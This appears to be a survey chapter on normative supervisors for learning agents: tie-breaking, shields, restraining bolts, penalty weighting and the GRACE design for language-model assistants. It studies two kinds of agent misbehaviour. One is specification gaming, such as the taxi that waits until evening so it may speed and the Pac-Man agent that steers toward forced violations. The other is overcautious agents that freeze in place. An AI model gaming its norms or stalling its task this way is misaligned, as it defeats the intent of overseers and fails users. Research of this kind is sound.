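If the agent gives up the full $\eta_i$ at every step, its discounted losses are $\eta_i+\gamma\eta_i+\gamma^2\eta_i+\dots=\eta_i/(1-\gamma)$, which equals $\delta_i$. Suppose the hospital accepts a total loss equivalent to waking half a patient, and the harms in the table are long-run totals. With $\gamma=0.9$, the slack per decision is 0.05 and all three quiet routes remain, but with $\gamma=0.99$ it is 0.005 and only A remains. The formula gives an agent that plans far ahead very little slack at each step. Wray and colleagues describe the formula as a worst-case guarantee that designers can relax in practice.

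They also allow the order of objectives to depend on the situation. In their driving example, if the driver is tired, a semi-autonomous car prioritizes roads where it can drive itself, with no slack. If the driver is alert, it prioritizes travel time, perhaps with some slack so that it can still use more of those roads. A hospital could similarly allow no slack near intensive care and some elsewhere. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025), which tested context-dependent priorities in simulation and on a mobile robot, acknowledges that deciding which objective comes first in each context has serious ethical implications. Deciding how much slack to allow has them too.

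Designers may add slack for two different reasons. If the simulator can't reliably distinguish 0.01 from 0.02, slack stops the supervisor from acting on noise, and the margin should match the measurement error. If the predictions are accurate, adding slack means accepting real harm in exchange for task value. Over 10,000 deliveries, taking B instead of A would wake about 200 people. Faster deliveries may justify this, but the hospital should decide that openly instead of leaving it to an engineer setting a tolerance for rounding errors.

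Leaving out slack also has a mathematical advantage. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, strict priorities guarantee that some policy is optimal from every starting state. Methods that maximize one objective subject to a limit on another don't generally have this property.

### Ways to break a tie

The agent can take only one option from the supervisor's best set. Here is how four tie-breaking rules would work on the original night routes, where A, B and C wake nobody.

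| Rule | Result | Task value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest task value | Always B | 7 | The same people may always bear the side effects |
| Lottery | A, B or C at random | 5 on average | Worse task performance |
| Ask a person | Whichever they choose | 3 to 7 | Delay, and demands on someone's attention |
| Change the agent's plan only for a strictly better one | Depends on the plan | Varies | The replacement may not be the best available |

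When the supervisor returns several equally good actions, the obvious default is for the agent to choose the one with the highest task value. This has no ethical downside if the tied actions affect everyone equally, but it works less well when every option breaks a norm. Alcaraz points out that an agent trained only on its task hasn't learned to predict future violations, so it may choose the tied action that leads to more of them.

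A lottery is the better rule when the tied actions affect different people, though it doesn't have to cover every decision. If two patients call at once, the robot could choose the patient by lottery and then use task value to choose the quickest way to reach that patient. Taking turns would spread the waiting more evenly still, but the robot would have to keep a record of whom it served last.

Asking a person to choose works if there is time. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that keeping a human in the loop isn't enough in many settings, such as when a self-driving car selects a new trajectory at every time step. But people can often decide on a general rule in advance. Wang describes a study of liver transplants that simulated hundreds of allocation rules and compared their effects on deaths, regional equality and transport distance. The researchers ruled out any rule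 that another beat on every measure and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once policymakers choose a rule, nobody needs to make a new value judgement each time an organ arrives.

### Changing the plan only for something better

A supervisor can also leave the agent's plan alone unless it finds a strictly better action. Héctor Muñoz-Avila, David Aha and Paola Rizzo tested this approach in *Moral Rebel Agents*, published in September 2026. Their "deontic" agent plans a sequence of actions, and before each action it compares the state that action would produce with those the alternatives would produce. If an alternative leads to a better state according to its norms, the agent takes that action instead and keeps the rest of the plan. Otherwise it proceeds as planned, even if other actions are equally good.

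The test was a simulated rescue on a 20 by 20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones of 4 by 4 squares. The agent had orders to save one particular victim within 45 time units and bring them to a safe haven. It could carry two people. Entering a hazard zone violated a norm. In one version it also added five time units per square, and in the other it added none. Each agent ran the same 1,000 random scenarios in both versions.

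| Agent | Respects the hazard norm | Saves other victims on the way | Assigned rescues completed, no time penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | 100% |
| Utilitarian | no | if it raises overall utility | 63.3% |
| Deontic | yes | no | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | if it raises overall utility | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | yes | if it can still save the assigned victim | 81.1% |

The three agents that respected the norm never entered a hazard zone in either version. With the time penalty, obeying the norm even helped the deontic agent, which completed 81.3% of its assigned rescues. The amoral agent completed only 72.6%, because its shortcuts through hazards used up the time. Without the penalty, obeying the norm lowered the deontic agent's completion rate by almost 19 percentage points.

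This loss probably occurred mostly because the hazard norm kept the agent from reaching some victims, and ties probably had little to do with it. Five zones of 16 squares cover up to a fifth of the grid, and the agent refuses to enter a zone even if the assigned victim is inside. The amoral agent's perfect record also shows that every scenario allowed enough time to reach the victim directly. A designer who thought saving a life should outweigh the hazard norm would have to change the norm, since no tie-breaking rule would help.

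The dutiful agent completed as many assigned rescues as the deontic agent. Without the time penalty, it saved 1.54 victims per scenario, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. Its extra condition, that a detour must not endanger the assigned rescue, kept it from abandoning one person for another who was closer.

The study didn't compare ways of breaking ties, so it can't show that keeping the planned action is better than choosing again at random or by task value. Its rule also only requires a replacement to be better than the planned action. On the night routes, a robot planning to take E could switch to D, which wakes two patients instead of five, even though three routes wake nobody. This problem didn't arise in the rescue grid because a move either entered a hazard or didn't, so any better move was also one of the best. When there are more than two levels of harm, the supervisor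 should choose the replacement from the best options.

### Picking, choosing and parity

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing from picking. We choose when differences in our preferences determine what we take, and we pick when we are indifferent. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of identical candies from which you may take one. You would rather have one than none, but you have no reason to prefer any particular candy, so you pick. Leibniz thought that real choice was impossible between things that are absolutely indifferent, because a choice needs a reason.

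Peter Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, separates picking from drawing lots and argues that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. The difference between picking and a lottery matters for machines. A person can pick without following any rule, but a program needs an instruction, such as taking the first item on the list, and will follow it every time. A pick that seems harmless in one case can become a policy that always favours the same patient, which a deliberate lottery avoids.

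The candies are equally good, but options can also be hard to rank without being equal. Wang's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who has to decide between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. The usual way to tell such options from equal ones is the small-improvement test. Suppose the student finds neither option better. If they were equal, a slight improvement to one should decide it. But he might still have no preference after learning that he could contribute a little more to the fight, in which case the options are incomparable.

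A single ethical score can't represent the student's situation, because if two options both score 5 and a small improvement raises one to 5.1, that one must win. A supervisor that compares actions in pairs can. Of the night routes, A and C delay the nurses, and B takes the camera past an open examination room. Shortening the delay on A by a second would make A better than C, so A and C are tied. If the designers still couldn't rank A against B even after that change, A and B are incomparable.

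The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that options like the student's can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On her view, parity isn't a failure of comparison or a lack of information, and when options are on a par, we can commit ourselves to one and so give ourselves a reason to choose it. She says current technology doesn't allow for hard choices of this kind. Wang criticizes her for not specifying which technologies she means, but agrees that today's AI agents can't identify such choices, because their designers build them as optimizers.

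Pareto optimization, a common method, can return several options because it keeps every option that no other option matches or beats on all objectives at once. Wang argues that this can't distinguish a hard choice from an easy one. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both stay on the list, since each is better on some objective. A supervisor would have the same problem if it treated options as incomparable whenever values conflict. It would return both a route that wakes fifty patients and one that delays a nurse by a second. The designers need to rank such pairs explicitly and leave pairs unranked only where they can't decide.

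### When the task decides a moral question

The main objection to leaving ties to the base agent applies to these gaps. When a gap separates B from A and C, the robot takes B because it is the fastest. It will act every night as if someone had judged that a quicker delivery justifies a camera near the examination room, though nobody has. Once the supervisor has returned all three routes, the patients' privacy no longer affects the choice, so the robot would take B even if it were faster by only a tenth of a point.

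Sen would answer that ethical reasoning has ruled out every route it can, so any of the remaining routes is a reasonable choice. Using task value to choose among them at least provides a reason, though not a moral one. Returning a single route wouldn't avoid the objection, because the supervisor's code would then have to choose between privacy and the nurses' time, perhaps by taking the first route on its list, and that choice would be harder to notice.

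These replies are convincing for a single decision with low stakes. Wang thinks it is appropriate to pick arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, but not in the student's case, where people feel obliged to deliberate until they can form a preference. He argues that AI agents can't resolve hard choices this way because they lack the autonomy to change their own objectives, and that it is unclear whether anyone should give them that autonomy. Task value is a poor substitute for deliberation when the stakes are high. It also isn't neutral, because it usually represents what the robot's owner wants, while other people lose their privacy.

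A supervisor could reduce the problem by labelling its results as exact ties or incomparable actions. For exact ties, the base agent can choose by task value, or by lottery if different people are affected. For incomparable actions with serious consequences, the supervisor could apply a rule the hospital has agreed with patients and staff, and ask a person if no rule exists and there is time. Minor cases could still go to the base agent, with its choices recorded. If the record showed the robot passing the examination room 300 nights a year, the hospital could decide whether to accept that.

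The record would also help when the agent switches plans. Suppose the robot is about to take a version of A that delays the nurses by 20 seconds. It switches to B, which is incomparable, and then a blocked corridor makes it switch to another version of A that delays them by 30 seconds. Each switch is acceptable by itself, because neither version of A is better or worse than B. But if the 20-second version is still available, the robot has ended up with a worse plan than its original one. A supervisor that only compares each proposed switch with the current plan won't detect this. To prevent it, the supervisor has to keep track of the options the robot has passed over and rule out anything worse than one that is still available.

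## How filtering affects what the agent learns and achieves

An agent can do badly even when its supervisor judges every move correctly, because the effects of a restriction build up over many moves. Neufeld and colleagues saw this when they tried to stop Pac-Man from eating any ghosts. With only this ban, he still ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, so they added a norm to keep him away from the power pellets, which make ghosts edible. The "cautious" version of this norm closed off the cells that held the pellets, while the "over-cautious" version closed off whole regions of 3 by 4 cells.

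| Norm base | Closed to Pac-Man | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Nothing | 90.7% | 1209.86 | 43 |
| Cautious | Cells with power pellets | 13.9% | 28.36 | 0 |
| Over-cautious | Regions with power pellets | 0% | −174.95 | 0 |

No agent could win under the over-cautious norm base, however well it played, because Pac-Man has to eat all the food to win and some of it is in the closed regions.

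Pac-Man can win under the cautious norm base because power pellets don't count as food, and in his best game he scored 1340 out of a possible 1370. But he usually lost, and Neufeld and colleagues give two reasons. First, closing the cells with power pellets creates four more places where a ghost can trap him, and the supervisor won't let him cross a power pellet even to save his life. Second, the policy learned the game without this norm, so it still rates the move onto the power pellet highest. When the supervisor removes that move, the second-best move is sometimes to stop. On the next turn nothing has changed, so he stops again, and he may stand there until a ghost eats him.

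Retraining could fix only the second problem, and the experiment doesn't show how many losses each one caused. But a similar norm that blocked dangerous places only while a ghost was nearby left the win rate at 90.1%, so a policy can still perform well under a brief block even if it was trained without one.

### Exceptions that the agent learns to use

Neufeld and colleagues tested a variant in which Pac-Man could eat any ghost after a first violation, and another in which he could then eat only ghosts of the same colour.

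| After the first violation | Violations in 1,000 games | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|
| The ban stays in force | 43 | 43 |
| He may eat ghosts of the same colour | 57 | 68 |
| He may eat any ghost | 55 | 97 |

The extra ghosts are unsurprising, since the norms allowed them. The rise in violations is more worrying. A single rare violation hardly affects what the agent learns, but Neufeld and colleagues think the agent learned from the points for further ghosts to move towards positions where it couldn't avoid eating one. The supervisor doesn't remove the moves that lead there, because each one complies with the norms. The researchers suggest withholding rewards that result from a violation.

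The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Counts of this size vary by about seven between batches of 1,000 games, so chance could explain a rise from 43 to 55 or 57.

Alcaraz found a clearer case with a simulated taxi on a 10-by-10 grid. The taxi must not speed, except in the evening with a passenger on board, when it counts as running late. In one version of the task, the taxi lost no points for time spent before picking someone up. The trained taxi waited for evening, collected its passenger and then drove fast. It broke no norm and earned 140.5 points, the most a compliant taxi could get. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. A step-by-step filter can't prevent it, because every step is permissible.

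### Dead ends and how to stay out of them

*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) describes a self-driving car whose planned route crosses a private road that it may not enter. If the supervisor detects this only at the entrance, the car has to turn round, which wastes time. If the street leading there is one-way, the car must either trespass or reverse illegally. Neufeld calls this a normative deadlock, a state in which every available action violates a norm. A violation becomes unavoidable even before the deadlock, as soon as the car turns into the one-way street, although driving down that street is legal.

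Shielding deals with dead ends before the agent starts. Applied to norms, the calculation works backwards:

1. Let $D_0$ be the set of states in which every action violates a norm. For the car, this is the end of the one-way street.
2. Add every state whose compliant actions may all lead into the set:

$$D_{k+1}=D_k\cup\{s:\ \text{every compliant action in }s\text{ may lead to }D_k\}.$$

3. Repeat until the set stops growing. This adds the rest of the street, one stretch at a time.
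4. In every other state, forbid the actions that may lead into the set. The car may no longer turn into the street.

A car that starts outside the final set always has a compliant action that keeps it outside. This guarantee requires a model of the environment good enough to work out where each action may lead. Neufeld's supervisor for Pac-Man works without such a model, so it can't predict which actions may lead to a trap.

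The word "may" also makes a strict shield very restrictive when outcomes are random. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, some unlucky sequence of ghost moves can probably trap him wherever he goes. A shield that tolerated no risk would therefore forbid eating power pellets, as the cautious norm base does. Some shields instead allow actions whose probability of leading to an unsafe state stays below a limit. If the agent starts inside the dead end, no shield can prevent it from breaking a norm, and what remains to be decided is which norm it breaks and when.

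### What temporal logic can express

Engineers usually write a shield's specification in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of states. Besides "and", "or" and "not", LTL has operators about time. $\Box p$ means that $p$ is true at every step, $\Diamond p$ that $p$ is true at some step, and $p\,\mathsf{U}\,q$ that $p$ stays true until $q$ becomes true. The rule that a robot never enters an isolation room is written $\Box\neg\text{enter}$.

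An LTL formula is either true or false of a whole run. This is a problem for expressing norms, which still apply after someone breaks them. If a designer combines this rule and the follow-up duty to disinfect before visiting anyone else in one formula, the formula is false whether the robot enters and then disinfects itself or enters and goes straight to the next patient, although the second run is plainly worse. Neufeld adds that LTL has no natural way to express permissions that act as exceptions, or rules by which one thing counts as another.

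Designers can get round part of this by writing a separate formula for each way of breaking a norm. In Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, the forms are these:

| Norm | Formula for its violation |
|---|---|
| When $\beta$ holds, $\alpha$ must hold | $\Diamond(\beta\wedge\neg\alpha)$ |
| After $\beta$, keep $\alpha$ true until the deadline $\delta$ | $\Diamond(\beta\wedge(\neg\delta\,\mathsf{U}\,\neg\alpha))$ |
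| After $\beta$, achieve $\alpha$ before the deadline $\delta$ | $\Diamond(\beta\wedge(\neg\alpha\,\mathsf{U}\,\delta))$ |

The last row could represent a duty to reach a patient within five minutes of a call. Its formula becomes true if the call comes and the robot hasn't arrived by the deadline. These formulas express only when someone has broken an obligation, not the obligation itself, but that is enough to attach a penalty to each norm. The defeasible logic of the Pac-Man supervisor has the opposite strengths. It handles exceptions and follow-up duties well, but not duties with deadlines.

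### Training with the norms

The simplest way to prepare an agent for a filter is to train it with the filter on. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for taking corridor X if it may pass a patient at the far end, but only 2 if it has to turn back. Corridor Y has no patient and gives a reward of 6. A robot trained without the filter enters X, is stopped from passing the patient and gets 2, while a robot trained with the filter takes Y and gets 6. In Dargasz's simulation with a blocked bridge, the robot made all its deliveries when it had trained with the filter and none when it hadn't.

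An agent that trains under a filter never tries the actions the filter removes, so it doesn't learn their consequences. This matters most in a deadlock, when the agent has to choose among actions it has never tried. Alcaraz raises a related objection to Jiminy, the advisory module that reconciles several stakeholders' norms. Because Jiminy intervenes before the agent acts, it can't learn from the consequences of the agent's actions, and the agent may end up doing what seems good under the norms instead of what is good. He thinks the Pac-Man supervisor has similar problems.

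The alternative is to let the agent act freely in training and penalize its violations. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, the theorem prover checks whether the norms forbid the action the agent takes. If they do, the agent receives −1 in a second reward, separate from the game score. The agent learns two Q-values for each action, one for the score and one for expected violations, and combines them to choose what to do.

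The test used a Pac-Man maze of 5 by 3 cells with one ghost, one power pellet and 11 food pellets. The norm base required Pac-Man to be "benevolent". It specified that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000.

| Training | Filter on during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
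|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | no | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Score and penalties | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Score only | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Score and penalties | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The filter alone prevented every violation but made the agent play very badly. The agent's play didn't suffer when it was trained with penalties and no filter, but it committed about 140 violations. With both, the agent won more often than in any other condition and ate only one ghost, which happened when Pac-Man and the ghost reached a power pellet at the same moment. The last two rows have the same norms and the same filter, so the gap of 40 percentage points between them comes from what the agent had learned. This gap is a better measure of how much adding a supervisor after training hurts performance than the result in the larger maze, where the plain ban barely affected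 the win rate.

That larger maze has too many states to store a value for each, so the agent estimated its Q-values from a few features, such as the number of ghosts within one step. After 300 training games, Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games with the filter alone, 34 with penalties alone, and 21 with both. The difference between 43 and 34 could be due to chance, but 21 is low enough to suggest that the penalized agent had learned to avoid some of the traps and that the filter blocked violations the agent had not learned to avoid.

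The agent's features also limit what it can learn from penalties. When the designers gave Pac-Man permission to eat blue ghosts, the agent trained with penalties kept avoiding both colours because its features didn't distinguish them. It ate 18 blue ghosts and 17 orange ones in 1,000 games. After the designers split the feature by colour and retrained the agent, it ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones. The filter worked with the original features, letting the agent eat 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones.

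An agent trained with penalties has to break the norms to learn them. This drawback isn't apparent in a maze, but a hospital robot can't learn by knocking over real patients. It would need a simulator that accurately models the very situations hospitals try to prevent.

### Restraining bolts

Some norms depend on earlier events, such as the duty to disinfect after entering an isolation room, and a penalty for a single action can't enforce them. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for such norms, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. An authority writes temporal formulas about features of the world that it can observe, which may differ from those the agent observes. The agent receives an extra reward whenever its run satisfies a formula.

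The method turns each formula into a small state machine that changes state as events happen. For the disinfection rule, two states would be "clean" and "has entered since the last disinfection". The agent's state includes the state of each machine, so an ordinary learning algorithm can distinguish a clean robot from a contaminated one in the same corridor.

Rewarding compliance works badly for norms, though. A robot that nobody has asked to do anything complies with most of its duties, so rewarding it for compliance gives it a reason to delay finishing its task and keep collecting rewards. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) penalizes violations instead. Its case studies cover exceptions, deadlines and follow-up duties. Since a norm can be broken more than once, a norm's machine resets after each violation so it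 can register the next.

In the later version, each norm has its own Q-value as well as its own penalty. This partly answers the old objection that a designer has to retrain the agent whenever the norms change. The designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero in the final choice, and restore it by putting the weight back. A completely new norm still needs training. The group also proved that any policy that is best for every norm at once minimizes the expected number of violations of each norm, with later violations counting for less. Where norms conflict, no such policy exists, and the designer has to rank them.

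### Breaking one norm to avoid breaking two

Neufeld's 2024 experiments show what an agent gains by looking ahead. A simulated merchant crosses a map, collects wood and ore, and sells them at a market. Every move must bring the merchant closer to the market. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, and the merchant can fight, try to escape, or negotiate by handing over the goods. The norms forbid entering these areas and require the merchant to negotiate if attacked. The merchant can avoid one dangerous area but not another.

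With a fixed penalty for any non-compliant action, the trained merchant avoided the second area but fought in the first. Once inside, it violated the ban on entering no matter what it did, so fighting and negotiating brought the same penalty, and fighting let it keep its goods. Neufeld therefore added a count of the norms that each action breaks. The new policy first keeps the actions with the fewest expected non-compliant steps in the long run. Among those, it keeps the ones that break the fewest norms now, and then picks the one with the highest task value. Fighting breaks two norms and negotiating breaks one, so the merchant negotiated and handed over its goods.

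On a modified map with four dangerous areas, a merchant who avoided the second would later have to pass through two more. The trained merchant entered the second area, committing one violation to avoid two. A filter that evaluated only the current move would have forbidden this. Both results are single learned paths on small maps, so they show that the mechanism can work but not how reliably.

Whether the agent makes that sacrifice depends on the discount factor. Suppose the later violations would come 8 and 10 steps from now. With $\gamma=0.9$, they count as $0.9^8+0.9^{10}\approx 0.78$ in total, while a violation now counts as 1, so the agent would stay out of the second area and break the norm twice later. Alcaraz recommends $\gamma=1$ for violations in tasks that are certain to end, so that distant violations count in full. Neufeld's long-run measure also counts the steps that contain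 violations rather than the number of norms broken, so an agent that follows it would rather break five norms in one step than one norm in each of two steps.

Consulting a theorem prover at every training step is slow, and many consultations are redundant because the norms depend on only a few facts about each state. Neufeld's program can instead calculate in advance a table of the number of violations for every combination of those facts and every action. For the merchant, this took 484 milliseconds, and 3,000 training episodes then took 21 milliseconds instead of 4,542. Including the preparation, that saves almost 90% of the time. But the table doubles in size with each additional fact, so 20 facts would need about a million entries for each action.

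### How large a penalty has to be

An agent that adds penalties to its task reward may still find a violation worth the price. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, whose 2021 method supplied the ethical weight in Dargasz's bridge simulation, call the task of preventing this ethical embedding. A policy is ethical in their sense if it gets the highest possible ethical value from every state. It is ethical-optimal if no other ethical policy achieves more of the task. The agent maximizes

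$$V(s)=V_{\text{task}}(s)+w\,V_{\text{ethical}}(s),$$

and they prove that if an ethical policy exists, there is a weight $w$ at which every policy that maximizes this sum is ethical-optimal.

A robot with three possible policies shows how the weight comes about.

| Policy | Task value | Expected violations | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 2 | $10-2w$ |
| Short detour | 7 | 1 | $7-w$ |
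| Long detour | 6 | 0 | $6$ |

The long detour scores higher than the short one when $w$ is above 1 and higher than the shortcut when $w$ is above 2, so it is the best policy at any weight above 2. Real problems have far too many policies to list, so the method uses an algorithm that calculates, for each state, only the combinations of task value and ethical value that are best under some weight. It then finds the smallest weight at which the ethical combination is best in every state.

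This prevents a reward for urgent samples from outweighing a penalty, but if somebody changes the reward, the weight has to be recalculated. Rare violations can also require a very high weight. If the shortcut caused one violation in 100 trips and the short detour weren't available, the robot would take the long detour only if $w$ exceeded 400. Neufeld objects that the designers still write the ethical rewards by hand, and that the group assumes there is a policy without violations, which rules out deadlocks.

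Later work on restraining bolts uses the same kind of calculation to find penalties for several norms in strict order of priority. The familiar weakness of strict priority showed up in the larger Pac-Man maze. An agent that put avoiding violations before everything else stayed at its starting point for the whole game, where it ran no risk of eating a ghost. In the small maze, an agent with the same priorities had learned the same policy as one with weighted penalties. In the larger maze, however, the agent had to estimate its Q-values, and under strict priority almost any estimated risk is enough to rule out moving.

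Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, describe the same danger for agents with neural network policies. If every useful action slightly raises the risk of breaking the most important norm, the agent ignores its task and all the other norms. They therefore let a large improvement on a less important norm outweigh a marginal loss on a more important one. They search for suitable penalties by training agents with different penalty values, because calculating them exactly is no longer feasible. Alcaraz's taxi had a blunter form of tolerance. On one map, a taxi that was allowed one violation cut across a small piece of pavement and earned more than the strict taxi, which stayed off the pavement. This tolerance is another form of slack, and it raises the same question of who decides how much to allow.

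### Judging whole policies

Instead of weighing ethics against the task, designers can reject policies that fail an ethical test. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, define an ethically compliant system as one that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ V^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(\pi)=\text{true},$$

where $\rho$ is a moral principle that approves or rejects a complete policy $\pi$. They work out three versions. A system based on divine command theory must never enter a forbidden state. One based on duties may neglect some of them, as long as the total expected penalty stays within a tolerance. One based on virtue ethics must act in line with examples of morally good behaviour. They use driving simulations to show that the approach is accurate, and a user study with experts in planning and robotics to show that developers can use it.

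A test on the whole policy can allow actions that a test on each step would forbid. Suppose a hospital accepts that a robot delays nurses by two minutes per shift. The policy can use both minutes at one busy junction, but a filter that allowed only a few seconds per decision would forbid that, even if the robot delayed nobody else all day. However, testing the whole policy requires the designer to know the environment well enough to calculate what the policy will do. The result also applies to the policy as a whole, so it is less useful than a supervisor's record for explaining why the robot blocked a particular nurse.

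Svegliato and colleagues define the "price of morality" as the difference in task value between the best policy overall and the best policy that passes the test. This measure distinguishes the task value lost to the norm itself from the value lost to the way designers enforce it. In the larger Pac-Man maze, the highest possible score is 2170, or 1370 without eating ghosts. The norm therefore lowers the maximum score by 800 points, whichever supervisor enforces it.

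### When a filter preserves the optimum

A filter does not lower the best task performance an agent can achieve if some optimal policy for the task never uses a removed action. That policy is still available, and removing actions can't create a better one. An agent trained without the filter also performs just as well under it if its Q-values are exact and the filter leaves at least one of the actions with the highest Q-value in every state, because each action it takes is then as good as the one it would have taken unsupervised.

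When the norms rule out the best policy, a designer can at most get the best acceptable one. Training under a maximally permissive supervisor achieves this for suitable specifications, provided that a filter can express the restriction. For example, if a hospital tolerates a robot delaying one nurse per shift, whether a delay is acceptable depends on whether there has already been one, so the robot's state must include that fact. Embedding with a large enough weight also reaches the best acceptable policy. An agent trained without the norms has no such guarantee, as the example of the robot in corridor X shows.

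All of these results describe agents that have learned perfectly. Even in the small Pac-Man maze, which has only 15 cells, the agent with penalties still ate a ghost in about one game in seven after 9,000 training games. This is a good reason to leave the filter on after training.

### Keeping a running total

Shields and expected violation counts look ahead. The running total of deviations that *Mechanical Conscience* proposes adds a record of what has already happened. In the simplest form, if $d(s_t,a_t)$ measures how far the action at step $t$ departs from what the norms require, the total after $T$ steps is

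$$D_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}d(s_t,a_t).$$

A robot that passes slightly too close to patients might deviate by 0.01 each time. A supervisor that ignores deviations below 0.05 would allow every pass, but after 500 passes the total is 5, the same as five serious violations worth 1 each. The hospital could set a limit on the total, beyond which the supervisor becomes stricter or calls someone. The total has the usual weakness of a common scale, and it doesn't record whether the deviations all affected the same patient. It also can't reveal a dead end in advance, since the car in the one-way street has a total of zero until it reaches the private road.

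## Supervising agents built on language models

Pac-Man has at most five moves, so the supervisor can check each one. A language model builds its output from tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model with a typical vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write $100{,}000^{20}=10^{100}$ different replies of 20 tokens. That is too many for a supervisor to check or for a designer to cover with individual norms.

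The wording of a reply often doesn't show whether it is harmful. At a reception desk, "She's in room 12" helps a patient's daughter but could endanger the patient if the visitor is a violent ex-partner. Norms for these agents therefore concern kinds of action, such as protecting private data. Jahn and colleagues, who designed GRACE, argue that we have reasons to respect privacy, not reasons to generate a particular sequence of tokens. They cite the philosopher Donald Davidson, who observed that we can describe the same movement as moving a finger, pulling a trigger or committing murder.

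The problem arises even when the options come from a short list. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) presents a method for working out what an agent would have done in other circumstances, and tests it on text games where the number of options changes from scene to scene. Methods that compare options token by token are not well defined in these games. This method instead compares how far the options tend towards physical harm, dishonesty or power-seeking.

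### Three modules in place of a list

GRACE divides each decision among three modules. If $o$ is what the system currently observes, they calculate

$$K=\text{Moral}(o),\qquad p=\text{Decide}(K,o),\qquad a=\text{Guard}(p,K,o).$$

The moral module returns $K$, a set of permitted kinds of action. The decision module, which contains the base agent, proposes a concrete action $p$ that serves its task and should belong to one of those kinds. The guard lets $p$ through as the final action $a$ if it belongs to at least one kind in $K$. Otherwise, the guard blocks $p$ and can either ask for another proposal or suggest one itself.

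Earlier supervisors returned $F(s)$, a list of the actions the agent may take. GRACE still defines such a set, every action that fits a kind in $K$, but the set doesn't have to be written out because the guard only tests whether a single proposed action belongs to it. This test can establish that a reply is permissible but not that it is the ethically best one, since a supervisor would have to compare it with all the others.

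The guard can easily check whether a phone number belongs to the emergency services, but whether a message respects a patient's autonomy is a matter of interpretation. Many kinds of action also take several steps. Reporting a danger, for example, means dialling, waiting and then giving a location, so the guard has to judge from the first step whether the rest is likely to follow. Jahn and colleagues accept that in some applications the guard can only estimate this.

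### From a privacy rule to an open conflict

Their main example is a hypothetical therapy assistant. It starts with two rules, in which $X$ stands for any piece of information or any request:

$$\delta_1:\ \text{private}(X)\rightarrow\text{protect}(X)\qquad\qquad \delta_2:\ \text{wish}(X)\rightarrow\text{follow}(X)$$

The second has priority, so a patient can ask the assistant to share something private. A depressed patient then writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves.

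1. The moral module registers one private fact, the patient's location, and no explicit wish. $K$ contains only "protect the location".
2. The decision module can't send help without revealing the location, so it proposes doing nothing.
3. The guard confirms that doing nothing reveals nothing, and lets it through.
4. A human advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the risk, because the harm was foreseeable.
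5. The moral module checks which part of the system was at fault. Reporting was not in $K$, so the other two modules did what $K$ required and the rules were incomplete.
6. It adds $\delta_3$, "if harm is foreseeable, report it", and ranks it above $\delta_1$, the only rule that had applied.

Doing nothing was a poor choice even under the original rules. The assistant could have kept talking to the patient, or given them a crisis line number, without telling anyone where they were going.

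Later, a patient sends the same message and adds a request not to intervene. All three rules now apply. Reporting the risk takes priority over privacy, but neither reporting nor following the patient's wish takes priority over the other. $K$ therefore contains both options, and in the example the decision module chooses to call for help because this best fits its goal of providing therapy. The guard then checks the number and blocks the call if it doesn't belong to an emergency service.

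### Should the decision module settle it?

Dargasz's earlier program would have picked one of the two duties at random. Jahn and colleagues let the base agent choose instead, so that the choice can use a neural network's estimates of how serious the danger is and whether an intervention would succeed.

But the conflict is open by accident, because the program ranked $\delta_3$ only above the rule that applied when the advisor objected. If the first patient had also asked for no intervention, the same correction would have ranked reporting above following wishes, and the second case would have had only one permitted answer. The conflict is open because the advisor hadn't seen the second case yet, not because anyone judged the two duties to be equal or incomparable.

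The base agent's goal is also a doubtful guide here. An assistant whose owner rewards it for satisfying patients has a reason to follow the wish even when doing so is dangerous. The assistant's reasons would be hidden in a neural network, which is the "flattening problem" that GRACE is supposed to solve.

A better arrangement would use the base agent's estimate as evidence. The moral module could have one rule for imminent danger and another for vague statements, and the base agent would report which applies. People could then read and dispute the priority. If the rules still left a risk of death, the assistant could alert a clinician on call.

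Another fault in the published calculation is that $\delta_3$ cancels the privacy rule whenever harm is foreseeable, even if the assistant then decides not to report it. The guard only requires a proposal to fit one permitted kind. On a literal reading, it would let an assistant that respected the wish not to intervene pass the patient's location to an advertiser. The designers would have to restore the duty of privacy when the assistant doesn't report the harm.

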